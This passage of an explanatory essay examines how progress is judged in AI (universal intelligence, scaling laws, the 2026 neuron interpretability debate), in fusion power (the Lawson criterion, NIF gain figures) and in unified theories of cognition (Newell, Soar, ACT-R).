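- μ is an environment, such as a game. It determines how likely each observation and reward is after each action. The sum Σ covers every environment that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward can't exceed 1.
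- *V*(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- *K*(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment on a chosen "reference machine", an idealised computer that can run any program.
- 2^(−*K*(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of program length halves it.

The weights favour agents that look for simple patterns. Most people who see the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 expect 10 to come next. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also produces those four numbers, but gives 58 as the fifth. Legg and Hutter treat the preference for the simpler pattern, known as Occam's razor, as part of intelligence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the definition.

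The table shows how the formula works with three imaginary environments and two agents. (A real description of chess would take far more than 10 bits.)

| Environment | Shortest program | Weight | Reward of chess specialist | Reward of general learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing game | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Maze | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Chess | 10 bits | 1/1024 | 1 | 0 |

The specialist scores 1/1024, or about 0.001, and the learner scores 0.6 × (1/8 + 1/32), or about 0.094. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a very basic program that only records which actions have led to rewards.

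Nobody can calculate Υ exactly. If someone finds a program that describes an environment, they know that *K* is at most the length of that program. To prove that no shorter program describes it, they would have to know what every shorter program eventually produces. Some of those programs run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify all programs that do.

Legg and Hutter reply that they are offering a definition, not a test, and compare it with the definition of randomness. If mathematicians called a sequence random whenever it passed a fixed list of tests, someone could construct a regular pattern that passes them all. The comparison gives a good reason to keep a definition separate from its tests, especially when developers have an incentive to raise their scores, but it doesn't show that Legg and Hutter's definition is the right one.

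### The choice of reference machine

Suppose we switch to a reference machine with chess built in, so that chess takes only 2 bits to describe, the guessing game 10 and the maze 12. The specialist's score rises to 0.25 and the learner's falls to about 0.0007, which reverses their ranking even though neither agent has changed.

Legg and Hutter knew that this could happen but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the reference machine was simple. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that without a restriction on the machine, the effect can be almost total. Their main example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on a given machine. They construct an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever, while any other first action leads to the maximum reward forever.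 They then give this environment, say, 99.9 percent of the total weight. AIXI now scores at most 0.001, and any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. By a similar method, they show that any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, can get arbitrarily close to the top score on some machine.

Allowing only "natural" machines would help, but nobody has found a satisfactory way to pick them out. Leike and Hutter consider requiring that the machine be easy to simulate on a standard machine, but point out that someone would then have to choose the standard machine.

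Another of their proofs shows a limit of the agreement rule, under which a step is progress only if it is an improvement by every admissible definition. If we treat success in each possible environment as a separate definition, no agent is ever better than another, because for any two agents that behave differently, some environment rewards the first and punishes the second. To rank agents, we have to decide which environments matter and how much. People who disagree about AGI disagree about this, so the formula shows the source of their dispute but doesn't resolve it.

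Theorists could also make progress on a theory of the best agent for all computable worlds without learning much about agents that are useful in ours. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) observes that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI. A dedicated driving system would do worse than AIXI across all environments but much better on actual roads, because its designers built in knowledge of roads.

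People may also mistake an elegant theory for an insight. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter called AIXI a mathematical "solution" of the AI problem, while acknowledging that it was more a definition than an algorithm. That seems too generous, because no computer can run AIXI and its ranking depends on an arbitrary choice. But the definition was exact enough for one of its inventors to help prove what was wrong with it, which nobody could do with "AI that matches human performance at all tasks".

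### Ability without theory

Engineers often build things that work long before anyone can explain them, and critics disagree about whether this matters. Early AI researchers had hoped that chess would serve their field as the fruit fly had served genetics. In 1997, the year Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, John McCarthy, who had given artificial intelligence its name, complained that computer chess had instead developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent decades breeding flies for races, learning some science but mostly producing very fast flies.

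His comparison supports the claim that people can get better at a task without learning what they hoped it would teach them. It is weaker when the product is valuable, as working software is, unlike fast flies. Competition can also produce general methods. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero used a single method to learn chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, which would have been hard to predict from Deep Blue.

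The computer scientist Richard Sutton drew almost the opposite conclusion from chess in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". He argued that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had built their own understanding of the subject into their programs. This helped for a while, but general methods based on search and learning overtook these programs as computing became cheaper. These cases are good evidence that engineers can build a strong chess program without a theory of chess, and that such a theory can even hold them back. They don't show that engineers can do without a theory of learning, because knowing which methods will keep improving with more computing is theoretical knowledge. Sutton's examples come from areas with plenty of recorded data or perfect simulations, and the lesson may not hold where both are scarce.

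Steam engines are probably the best example of progress without theory. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of a mine in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published the first general theory of heat engines in 1824. In the meantime engineers improved their machines mainly by trial and measurement. By the 1830s the best engines in Cornwall did more than ten times as much work per bushel of coal as Newcomen's, although hardly any engineers had read Carnot.

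The theory added knowledge of a limit. In its modern form, the largest share of heat that any engine can turn into work is

1 − *T*(cold) / *T*(hot),

with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. An engine with steam at 150°C (423 kelvin) and a condenser at 40°C (313 kelvin) can't exceed 1 − 313/423, or 26 percent, however well people build it. Engineers could now tell how much room for improvement was left, and that hotter steam would create more. No comparable formula exists for language models, so researchers can't yet say whether current methods have a ceiling below AGI.

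The comparison with AI fails because AI developers have no agreed measure of general intelligence. Mine owners agreed that an engine should raise as much water as possible for each bushel of coal, so engineers could recognise an improvement without a theory. Nguyen argues that in modern AI, testing substitutes for understanding. Testing works for a task with a clear measure of success, but we can't learn from it whether we have chosen the right task.

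### Scaling laws as a partial theory

AI researchers do have some laws that predict results in advance. The best known concern a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this formula:

loss = 1.69 + 406 / *N*^0.34 + 411 / *D*^0.28

*N* is the number of adjustable values in the model and *D* is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in its training data. With 70 billion values and 1.4 trillion tokens, the predicted loss is 1.94. Increasing both tenfold, which takes about 100 times as much computing, lowers it to 1.81, and no amount of computing would bring it below 1.69. Other researchers have since revised the constants.

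Scaling laws do well on Lakatos's test. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. The prediction came before the result and lay far outside the range of the earlier data.

But a developer can't use a drop in loss from 1.94 to 1.81 to predict which new things the model will be able to do. Suppose the model has to get all ten steps of a task right. If its accuracy on each step rises from 70 to 90 percent, its success rate on the whole task rises from 3 to 35 percent. To predict this jump, a developer would need to know how accuracy on these steps depends on loss, which the scaling law doesn't include. OpenAI also described a reasoning task on which larger models had been doing worse, until GPT-4 did very well.

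Scaling laws are therefore a theory of text prediction and only indirectly of ability. Researchers can agree on how far a model is from a loss of 1.69, but they don't define AGI as reaching that loss.

### The 2026 dispute about neurons

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a neural network does by studying its parts. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron, a small unit that outputs one number, "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding". One well-known example, from a network that classified images, was active for cars seen from the front but also for the faces of cats. Many other neurons seemed to respond to similar mixes of unrelated things.

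The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons. To separate these concepts, researchers trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to translate the first network's activity into a longer list of "features".

In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find the first supposed example of superposition, in an image model, in 2019. According to the essay, the late layers of that model were confusing because its design was flawed and the tools for studying it were weak. After ordinary design improvements, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. In Qwen3-32B, an open language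 model, roughly 90 percent of neurons have one main job, if positive and negative activity are counted separately.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), fellows at Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at how neurons affect a model's output. They describe a neuron that is active for two unrelated inputs, a password-cracking tool and the author of the fourth Gospel. The tool is called John the Ripper, and in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

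The new view has also passed a test of the kind Lakatos wanted. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents describe what makes individual neurons active. New passages written from these descriptions activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This probably wouldn't have worked if the descriptions had only summarised old examples. The descriptions also predicted with 95 percent accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage, but the comparison was with random text, which is an easier test than telling apart passages on similar subjects, such as Colorado and Utah.

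testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks for harder tests, on material such as gibberish and prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. This is a reasonable demand, because people most need to predict a model's behaviour in unusual situations.

The new view could also degenerate. Cammarata explains many apparently mixed neurons by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's job grows offshoots. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then the phrase "do it yourself". With enough imagination, a researcher who has already seen two uses of a neuron could connect almost any pair in this way. Researchers would have much better evidence if they predicted a neuron's next offshoot during training and then found it.

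Even if single neurons are understandable, whole networks may not be. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 models need for each token to keep their loss from rising more than 2.9 percent. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. At one description per second, a person would need almost 80 hours to read about the neurons the largest model needs for a single token.

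Superposition isn't necessarily a mistake everywhere. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) still expects it in the residual stream, the shared channel that a network's layers use to pass on information.

### Does correcting a framework count as progress?

If the new view is right, the field has returned to the neurons it started with, after several years of building tools to replace them. The three accounts of progress imply different verdicts on this return.

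The benchmark-based account gives no clear answer. Cammarata recalls that a 2023 OpenAI project found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable. The size of the rise to 90 percent is hard to judge because the two studies used different models and different standards, and the newer figure depends on what counts as "one job".

Researchers did have a shared way to score autoencoders. They replaced part of a model's activity with the autoencoder's version and measured how well the model still worked. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimates that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time usually made a model predict text as poorly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing. Under the benchmark-based account, later improvements in this score would have counted as progress, even if autoencoders were an unnecessary detour.

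On the capability-based account, the correction matters if people can do more with it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using neurons to steer a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods. The gain is modest, and it is mainly that neurons need no extra training.

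Practical needs are also changing what researchers work on. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding how networks work. It now focuses on research likely to help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. This shift may count as progress under the capability-based account even if it slows the development of theory.

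The correction gets the most credit under the theory-based account. Researchers who return to neurons now know more than those who first studied them, because they can explain why the "John" neuron looked confusing and can predict what will activate other neurons. But an observer who uses this account must also withdraw some earlier praise. In 2024, an observer could reasonably have counted the theory of superposition in neurons as an advance in understanding. If the theory was wrong, researchers had gained less understanding than they thought. Observers should expect to revise some of their verdicts on today's theories too.

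## How has progress toward fusion power been judged?

Fusion researchers want to generate electricity by fusing light atomic nuclei, as the Sun does. In 1955, early in this effort, the British physicist John Lawson calculated how hot, dense and well insulated the fuel must be for fusion to release as much energy as it takes to heat the fuel. Researchers still measure progress against his result, although they disagree about what a machine must do to count as a success.

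### The power balance

The easiest fuel to use is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Their nuclei repel each other and fuse only if they collide at very high speed, so the fuel has to be extremely hot. At such temperatures it is a plasma, a gas whose electrons have separated from the nuclei. Each fusion produces a neutron and a helium nucleus. The neutron escapes with 80 percent of the energy, and in a power plant it would heat a surrounding structure to make steam for a turbine. The helium nucleus carries the other 20 percent, stays in the plasma and helps keep the plasma hot.

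The plasma loses energy by radiating X-rays and by leaking heat. The energy confinement time, τ, is the time it would take to lose all its heat at the current rate of leakage. Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, derive Lawson's result by comparing heating with losses. For each cubic metre of a plasma that keeps itself hot,

¼*n*²*RE* ≥ *Cn*²√*T* + 3*nT*/τ

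The left side is the heating from helium nuclei. On the right, the first term is radiation and the second is leakage. Here *n* is the number of fuel nuclei per cubic metre, *T* is the temperature, *E* is the energy of one helium nucleus and *C* is a constant. *R* measures how readily the nuclei fuse, and depends only on temperature. Dividing by *n*² and rearranging gives

*n*τ ≥ 3*T* / (¼*RE* − *C*√*T*)

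The Lawson criterion for ignition describes the point at which the plasma needs no outside heating. Lawson's original version ignored heat leakage, which later researchers added. Physicists give plasma temperatures in kiloelectronvolts (keV), and 1 keV is about 12 million degrees Celsius. Below 4.3 keV, the plasma radiates more energy than the helium nuclei supply, so it can't ignite however dense or well insulated it is.

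Multiplying both sides by *T* gives a requirement for the triple product, *nT*τ, which is density times temperature times confinement time. For deuterium and tritium, the lowest value that allows ignition is about 2.9 × 10²¹ keV·s/m³, at a temperature of 14 keV. At the same temperature, about a sixth of that value is enough for fusion to release as much power as the plasma absorbs from outside.

Researchers can pursue this number with very different machines. A tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that holds plasma with magnets, might have 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre, far fewer than the molecules in the same volume of air. At 14 keV, it would have to retain its heat for about two seconds. The National Ignition Facility (NIF), at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, uses lasers to crush a tiny capsule of fuel. It reaches densities above 10³¹ nuclei per cubic metre but holds them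 for less than a ten-billionth of a second.

Density and time can substitute for each other, but temperature can't substitute for either. MagLIF, an experiment at Sandia National Laboratories, achieved a triple product of more than 10²¹ at only 2.6 keV. That would be impressive at 14 keV, but a plasma at 2.6 keV is too cold to ignite.

People can also inflate a triple product. Wurzel and Hsu warn that advocates of a design sometimes use the pulse length instead of the energy confinement time. If a machine keeps a plasma going for 100 seconds by constantly reheating it, but the plasma loses its heat in a tenth of a second, this mistake multiplies the result by 1,000.

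### From scientific gain to affordable electricity

Researchers express success as a gain, meaning energy out divided by energy in, but they count the inputs at different places:

- **Fuel gain** is fusion energy divided by the energy that the fuel absorbs.
- **Scientific gain** is fusion energy divided by the heating energy that reaches the plasma or, in a laser machine, the target.
- **Wall-plug gain** is fusion energy divided by the electricity that the machine uses.
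- **Engineering gain** is the electricity left over for the grid divided by the electricity that the machine uses. A plant produces net electricity if this is above 0.

Electricity is affordable if its cost per megawatt-hour is low enough to compete with other sources. This cost is the lifetime cost of the plant divided by the electricity it sells, and it can be too high however large the gain is.

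Scientific and engineering gain are related by

engineering gain = *a* × *b* × (scientific gain + 1) − 1

where *a* is the share of heat that the plant turns into electricity and *b* is the share of its electricity that reaches the plasma or target as heating. The "+ 1" is there because the heating energy also ends up as heat that the plant can use.

On 5 December 2022, NIF's lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules (MJ) to a target, which released 3.15 MJ of fusion energy. The facility drew about 300 MJ from the grid to fire the lasers. Its best later shot, on 7 April 2025, released 8.6 MJ from 2.08 MJ of laser light, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026). The table assumes that the later shot also used 300 MJ of electricity and that the fuel absorbed 0.9 percent of the laser energy, which is typical for this kind of target. It also assumes that a power plant could turn 40 percent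 of the heat into electricity, although NIF has no equipment for doing so.

| Measure | December 2022 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel gain | about 170 | about 460 |
| Scientific gain | 1.54 | 4.13 |
| Wall-plug gain | 0.011 | 0.029 |
| Engineering gain | −0.993 | −0.986 |

The 2022 shot released about 170 times as much energy as the fuel absorbed, but about a hundredth of the energy the facility used. The experiment can look like a success or a failure depending on which of these figures is quoted.

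The poor result for electricity is mostly due to the lasers, which turn less than 1 percent of their electricity into light on the target. NIF was designed for research, not power generation. A plant with lasers that were 10 percent efficient would break even on electricity at a scientific gain of 24. Wurzel and Hsu think a practical plant would need a gain of about 100 with lasers but only about 20 with magnets, because magnetic machines deliver heat much more efficiently.

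Even specialists who use the same formulas choose different milestones. Lawson required a gain of 2, not ignition, for a "useful" reactor. Wurzel and Hsu reserve the name "Kitty Hawk moment", after the site of the Wright brothers' first flight, for a wall-plug gain of 1.

### Did NIF achieve ignition in 2021 or 2022?

In laser fusion, physicists often define ignition by what happens inside the fuel capsule. The lasers create a small hot spot at the centre, and the capsule ignites if fusion heats the hot spot enough to start a burn that spreads through the colder fuel around it. One version of this test requires that, by the moment of peak fusion, the helium nuclei produced by fusion have put at least 1.4 times as much energy into the hot spot as it contains at that moment.

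Others preferred a definition based on the energy budget. In a 1997 review, the US National Academies noted the lack of consensus and defined ignition as producing more fusion energy than the laser delivers, a scientific gain above 1.

On 8 August 2021, a NIF shot released about 1.3 MJ from 1.9 MJ of laser energy. This scientific gain of about 0.7 failed the Academies' test. But Wurzel and Hsu (2025), in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, count the shot as having ignited the hot spot and started a spreading burn. At the time, Research & Development World carried the more cautious description that the shot had put researchers "at the threshold of fusion ignition".

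The hot-spot definition seems better for understanding what changed. In the best shots earlier that year, the fuel reached about 5.6 keV and released at most 0.17 MJ. In August it reached 10.9 keV and released almost eight times as much energy, as expected if the fuel had begun to heat itself. A gain of 1 marks no comparable change in the fuel's behaviour. But the Academies' definition is easier for outsiders to check, because researchers can measure the fusion and laser energies much more directly than a hot spot's energy balance, which they have to infer. That definition also predated the result by 24 years, so nobody could reasonably accuse those who used it of choosing it to suit the outcome.

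The December 2022 shot passed both tests, which largely ended the practical dispute after 16 months. The Academies' definition has prevailed in popular accounts. For example, Gizmodo's *Record-Breaking Fusion Lab More Than Doubles Its 2022 Energy Breakthrough* describes that shot as the first time scientists achieved ignition.

The triple product is also a less useful measure of progress once fuel ignites. The August 2021 shot at NIF released about 25 times as much energy as one in August 2017, but its triple product was slightly lower. Ignited fuel blows itself apart sooner, which shortens the confinement time. Wurzel and Hsu therefore stop using the triple product for NIF after the 2021 shot and follow scientific gain instead.

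### Seventy years of triple products

Wurzel and Hsu compiled results from experiments since the 1950s, mostly from peer-reviewed papers. The table gives some of the main results for magnetic machines.

| Year | Machine | Triple product (keV·s/m³) |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | ZETA | 9.0 × 10¹⁴ |
| 1969 | T-3 | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ |
| 1974 | TFR | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| 1978 | Alcator A | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ |
| 1984 | Alcator C | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
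| 1991 | JET | 6.1 × 10²⁰ |
| 1995 | TFTR | 7.9 × 10²⁰ |
| 2021 | JET | 2.2 × 10²⁰ |
| 2023 | JET | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |

Between 1969 and 1984 the record rose 6,000-fold, doubling about every 14 months. It then took about four years to double. TFTR, a tokamak at Princeton, set the record in 1995, and no other magnetic machine in the 2025 compilation had beaten it.

The usual explanation for the slowdown is that each further step required a larger, more expensive machine. NIF cost $3.5 billion, and ITER, an international tokamak under construction in southern France, has cost more than $25 billion. Researchers also began to pursue other aims. In its last campaigns JET, a European tokamak in England, ran long pulses to prepare for ITER instead of trying to set a triple-product record. It set records for the energy released in a single pulse, with 59 MJ in 2021 and 69 MJ in 2023, but would seem to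 have got worse if judged only by the triple product.

JET has reached the highest scientific gain of any tokamak, although TFTR holds the record for triple product. JET's gain of 0.63, reached in 1997, was about four times that of TFTR's record shot. TFTR's plasma was at 43 keV, well above the range of about 10 to 30 keV in which a higher triple product should bring a higher gain.

Laser fusion has advanced the most since then. NIF's scientific gain rose from 0.01 in 2013 to 0.09 in February 2021 and 4.13 by April 2025. The rise was uneven, with a shot in September 2022 reaching only 0.59, less than the one in August 2021. The 2025 record shot used a target design that had released 5 MJ in an earlier test, and the laboratory attributes the improvement to a better-made target and better control of the lasers.

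Private companies have also raised the triple products of designs that had received less attention. In 2022 Zap Energy's FuZE, which squeezes a thin column of plasma with an electric current, reached about 1.2 × 10¹⁸, a level tokamaks had reached by 1974. The FuZE figure relies on an assumption about how fast the plasma loses heat, which Wurzel and Hsu say needs further study.

### The leading machines in late 2026

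In August 2026, NIF was still the only machine with a scientific gain above 1 (Shankland, 2026, *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*). That February, its director had reported growing damage to the optics and a temporary limit on laser energy (Brunton, 2026, *National Ignition Facility Update*). In April, the US government approved an upgrade to increase the laser's energy. The agency in charge of the nuclear weapons stockpile says the upgrade is for stockpile research (NNSA, 2026).

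Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), Shankland's employer, is building a tokamak called SPARC in Massachusetts. *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round* (Trabish, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive described the machine as "about 80% complete" in August. CFS expected to start operating it within months and has designed it for a scientific gain above 10. The projected temperature, density and confinement time at the centre of the plasma are 20 keV, 4 × 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre and 0.77 seconds, which give a triple product of about 6.2 × 10²¹, or eight times TFTR's record. Outsiders can compare these projections with past results, but they can't yet check whether the plasma will behave as the company predicts.

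ITER's builders have installed seven of the nine large modules that will form its ring. In *全球最大“人造太阳”建造又有新进展*, Luo (2026) reports for the news agency Xinhua that the builders expect to install the last two by the second quarter of 2027. They will then have to weld the sections together. Wurzel and Hsu list ITER's projected results under 2039.

Smaller companies also announce records, and Lawson's theory helps to put them in proportion. In October 2026 General Fusion said its plasma had passed 1 keV (MindLounge, *Why there's a fusion 'breakthrough' every year, but still no power plant*, 2026), which is less than a quarter of the lowest temperature at which ignition is possible even with perfect insulation. In August another company, Fuse, claimed the highest neutron yield of any commercial fusion company, 1.27 × 10¹² neutrons in one shot (Proctor, *Fuse Touts 'Highest' Neutron Yield by Any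 Fusion Company*, 2026). Since each neutron comes with at most 17.6 million electronvolts of fusion energy, the shot released at most about 3.6 joules, while NIF's best shot released over two million times as much.

### Agreeing on progress while disputing arrival

Supporters of laser fusion and magnetic fusion can both accept the Lawson criterion because it follows from the conservation of energy and measured fusion rates, and doesn't depend on anyone's idea of what a successful machine should look like. Fusion researchers had this theory before any machine came close to meeting its requirements, whereas physicists had to improve their thermometers for two centuries before they had a good theory of temperature.

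If a type of machine has fixed efficiencies, raising its scientific gain also raises its wall-plug and engineering gains. Researchers who define the goal differently can therefore agree that a rise in scientific gain from 1.54 to 4.13 is progress, as the agreement rule requires, and disagree only about whether the machine has reached the goal.

Comparing different types of machine is harder. Suppose a laser plant has NIF's record gain of 4.13 and lasers that are 10 percent efficient. It would generate 0.4 × 0.1 × 5.13, or about 21 percent, of the electricity it used. A magnetic plant with a gain of only 2, but heating that is 70 percent efficient, would generate 0.4 × 0.7 × 3, or 84 percent. Which plant is ahead therefore depends on whether they are judged by scientific gain or net electricity. But because everyone accepts the formula, they can trace the disagreement to the efficiency of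 the heating, which can be measured.

### What the triple product leaves out

A machine could exceed the Lawson criterion and still be useless as a power plant. Wurzel and Hsu treat energy gain as one of three equally important requirements, along with economics and social acceptance.

One problem is that the neutrons that carry most of the energy damage the materials they hit. Suppose a plant produces 500 megawatts of electricity and costs $700 million a year to finance and run. If it operates 80 percent of the time, its electricity costs about $200 per megawatt-hour. If replacing damaged walls limits it to 40 percent, the cost doubles to $400, even though the plasma performs just as well.

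The triple product also doesn't measure whether a plant could get enough tritium. Half of any stock decays in 12.3 years, and very little exists in nature. A plant that supplied 1,000 megawatts of electricity all year at 40 percent efficiency would burn about 140 kilograms of tritium, while the world's civilian stock is a few tens of kilograms. Fusion plants would therefore have to make their own by surrounding the plasma with lithium, which produces tritium when neutrons strike it. Each fusion uses up one tritium nucleus and releases one neutron. Since some neutrons miss the lithium, designers have to add materials that multiply them.

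Companies' choices suggest that investors take these other requirements seriously. Wurzel and Hsu noted in their first survey that most private fusion companies had chosen designs with lower triple products than tokamaks or laser machines had already achieved, hoping those designs would be cheaper and easier to build. The companies may be wrong, but their choice is reasonable, and the design that leads on energy gain may not be the first to supply affordable electricity.

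### Why fusion stayed "thirty years away"

*Fusion's best-funded bet raised another $1bn* (Dina, 2026) repeats the old joke that fusion is always 30 years away. The triple product rose about 40,000-fold between 1969 and 1995. A forecast can fail even if every measurement behind it is correct, so missed forecasts do not show that the reported progress was never real.

Someone in 1984 who expected the triple product to keep doubling every 14 months would have predicted that it would reach the minimum for ignition by about 1990. The prediction would have failed because the next improvements needed machines that were much more expensive and took a long time to build. A machine has no triple product until it runs, so the record can stay flat while ITER's builders do a lot of work installing modules.

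The physics can improve without bringing fusion power any sooner, because other tasks can hold it up. Suppose engineers need 20 years to develop durable walls and a tritium supply, and can finish only after a machine has produced intense fusion for long periods. Doubling the triple product then brings that machine closer but doesn't shorten the 20 years. Trabish reports that experts remain divided over when fusion could become commercial. If SPARC reaches a gain of 10, they will have much less reason to doubt the plasma physics, but their estimates could still differ by decades because they disagree about the walls, the tritium and the price.

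## How has progress toward a general theory of cognition been judged?

Cognitive scientists study how people perceive, remember, learn and decide. Some want a single theory that explains all of this, but they have no equivalent of the Lawson criterion. They disagree about what such a theory would have to explain, and no physical quantity measures how much they have explained so far.

### Newell's complaint

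In *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win* (1973), Allen Newell, a pioneer of AI and cognitive psychology, commented on a symposium where several of his favourite experimenters had presented their work. He admired the experiments but doubted that they would ever add up to a science of the mind.

Newell listed 59 phenomena that psychologists had discovered and then studied in many further experiments. They tried to explain these findings by settling either-or questions, and he listed 24, such as whether the mind processes things one at a time or in parallel. This approach resembles the game of twenty questions, in which twenty yes-or-no answers can single out one of about a million possibilities, but only if every answer is right. If each has a 90 percent chance of being right, the chance that all twenty are is only 12 percent. Newell thought psychologists never really settled their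 questions.

In one experiment, people hear three items in the left ear while hearing three others in the right. They find it easier to repeat everything from one ear and then the other than to repeat the items in simultaneous pairs. In the 1950s Donald Broadbent attributed this to the time people need to switch attention between ears. Hundreds of papers later, a 1972 article proposed that only the time each item spends in memory matters. Newell was confident that this article would not settle the issue either.

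He thought one reason was that people can do the same task by different methods. If psychologists average over the methods, they may find a pattern that fits nobody. Suppose ten people each grasp a rule suddenly, one on the first trial, another on the second, and so on. The group's average rises by 10 percentage points per trial, although nobody learned gradually.

Researchers tended to carry forward only a brief summary of earlier results, so a new paper could challenge one finding without accounting for the others. Newell saw more accumulation in AI, where people kept producing programs that did everything earlier ones did and more. An observer can check whether a new program does this without knowing what a finished theory would look like.

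Newell suggested three remedies:

- **Complete models.** Researchers should write programs that actually perform the experimental task, including the rules that determine which step comes next.
- **One complex task.** They could study a single task, such as chess, in full. Donald Dansereau had modelled how people work out sums like 17 × 638 in their heads. He measured the time for each mental step in separate small experiments, instead of adjusting the times until the whole model fitted.
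- **One program for many tasks.** They could build a single system that takes the instructions for many different experiments and carries them out.

Allen Newell imagined looking back on psychology from 1992, the year he expected to retire. He died that year, after working on the third remedy for much of the time in between. Mind Hacks' *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win* (2015) recounts that this work led him to Soar, a system he presented as a unified theory of cognition.

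### How a unified theory models a task

A unified theory of cognition is one set of mechanisms meant to explain behaviour in every kind of mental task. Researchers usually write it as a cognitive architecture, a program whose memories, basic operations and ways of learning stay the same from task to task while its knowledge changes. Keeping these fixed makes it harder to invent a new mechanism to explain each experiment. A model of short-term memory might fit the results of a word-list experiment exactly and still be wrong about human memory because its capacity is too small to follow a story.

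Soar chooses its actions with if-then rules. When the rules don't determine what to do next, it treats that as a new problem, solves it and stores the solution as another rule. In Newell's version, all learning happened this way.

ACT-R, developed by the psychologist John Anderson and colleagues, also has if-then rules, but combines them with numbers that determine how easily it retrieves a memory. Niels Taatgen used it to model how children learn the English past tense. For "give", the model can try to retrieve "gave" from memory, or it can retrieve a pair such as "live" and "lived" and copy the pattern. After copying the pattern many times, it forms a general rule, "add -ed", and starts to produce "gived". But it keeps receiving "gave" as input, and that memory eventually becomes strong enough to override the rule. Children also tend to get such verbs right, then wrong, then right again.

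Leaving aside noise and context, the strength of a memory in ACT-R is

strength = ln(Σ *t*^−0.5)

where *t* is the time since each occasion on which the model used the memory, and the sum covers all of them. The time needed to retrieve the memory is proportional to 1 / Σ *t*^−0.5. If the model last used "gave" 100 seconds ago, the sum is 0.1. If it also used the word 25 seconds ago, the sum is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, and retrieval is three times as fast. Memories of rare words fade and the rule takes over, which would explain why irregular verbs are mostly common ones.

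### The Newell test

In 1980 and 1990 Newell listed what a theory of the mind should account for. Anderson and Christian Lebiere reduced his lists to 12 criteria in 2003 and called the result the Newell test. They applied it to ACT-R and to classical connectionism, which models thought with networks of simple units that learn by adjusting the connections between them.

| Criterion | ACT-R | Classical connectionism |
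|---|---|---|
| Behaves flexibly | Better | Mixed |
| Works at human speed | Best | Worse |
| Behaves in useful, adaptive ways | Better | Better |
| Uses vast knowledge | Mixed | Worse |
| Copes with errors and surprises | Better | Mixed |
| Combines different kinds of knowledge | Mixed | Worse |
| Uses natural language | Worse | Better |
| Accounts for consciousness | Worse | Worse |
| Learns | Better | Better |
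| Accounts for child development | Worse | Better |
| Accounts for evolution | Worst | Worst |
| Fits the brain | Worse | Best |

These grades compare each theory only with itself. Each column must contain one "best", four "betters", two "mixeds", four "worses" and one "worst". Anderson and Lebiere had planned to give letter grades, but after deciding to include a rival theory, they thought it wrong to grade their own against it. The table can show researchers where each theory needs work, but not which theory is ahead.

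Some commentators used the grades to compare theories anyway. Wayne Gray and colleagues counted the grades on the six criteria most relevant to designing equipment for people, and took ACT-R's better marks as support for choosing it over connectionism. The marks don't support that choice, because a weak theory's "best" can be poorer than a strong theory's "worst". Paul Verschure graded his own robot-control system and gave it three "bests".

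Others objected to the criteria. Petros Gelepithis wanted to remove evolution and complained that the list left out emotion, creativity and social life. David Spurrett wanted to add the use of the body and its surroundings, as when Tetris players rotate a piece on the screen because this is quicker than rotating it mentally. Stephen Grossberg and Ron Sun said that Anderson and Lebiere had graded too narrow a version of connectionism, and that other neural models would do better. A list of criteria makes a contested goal more definite, but people who disagree about the goal have reason to disagree about the list too.

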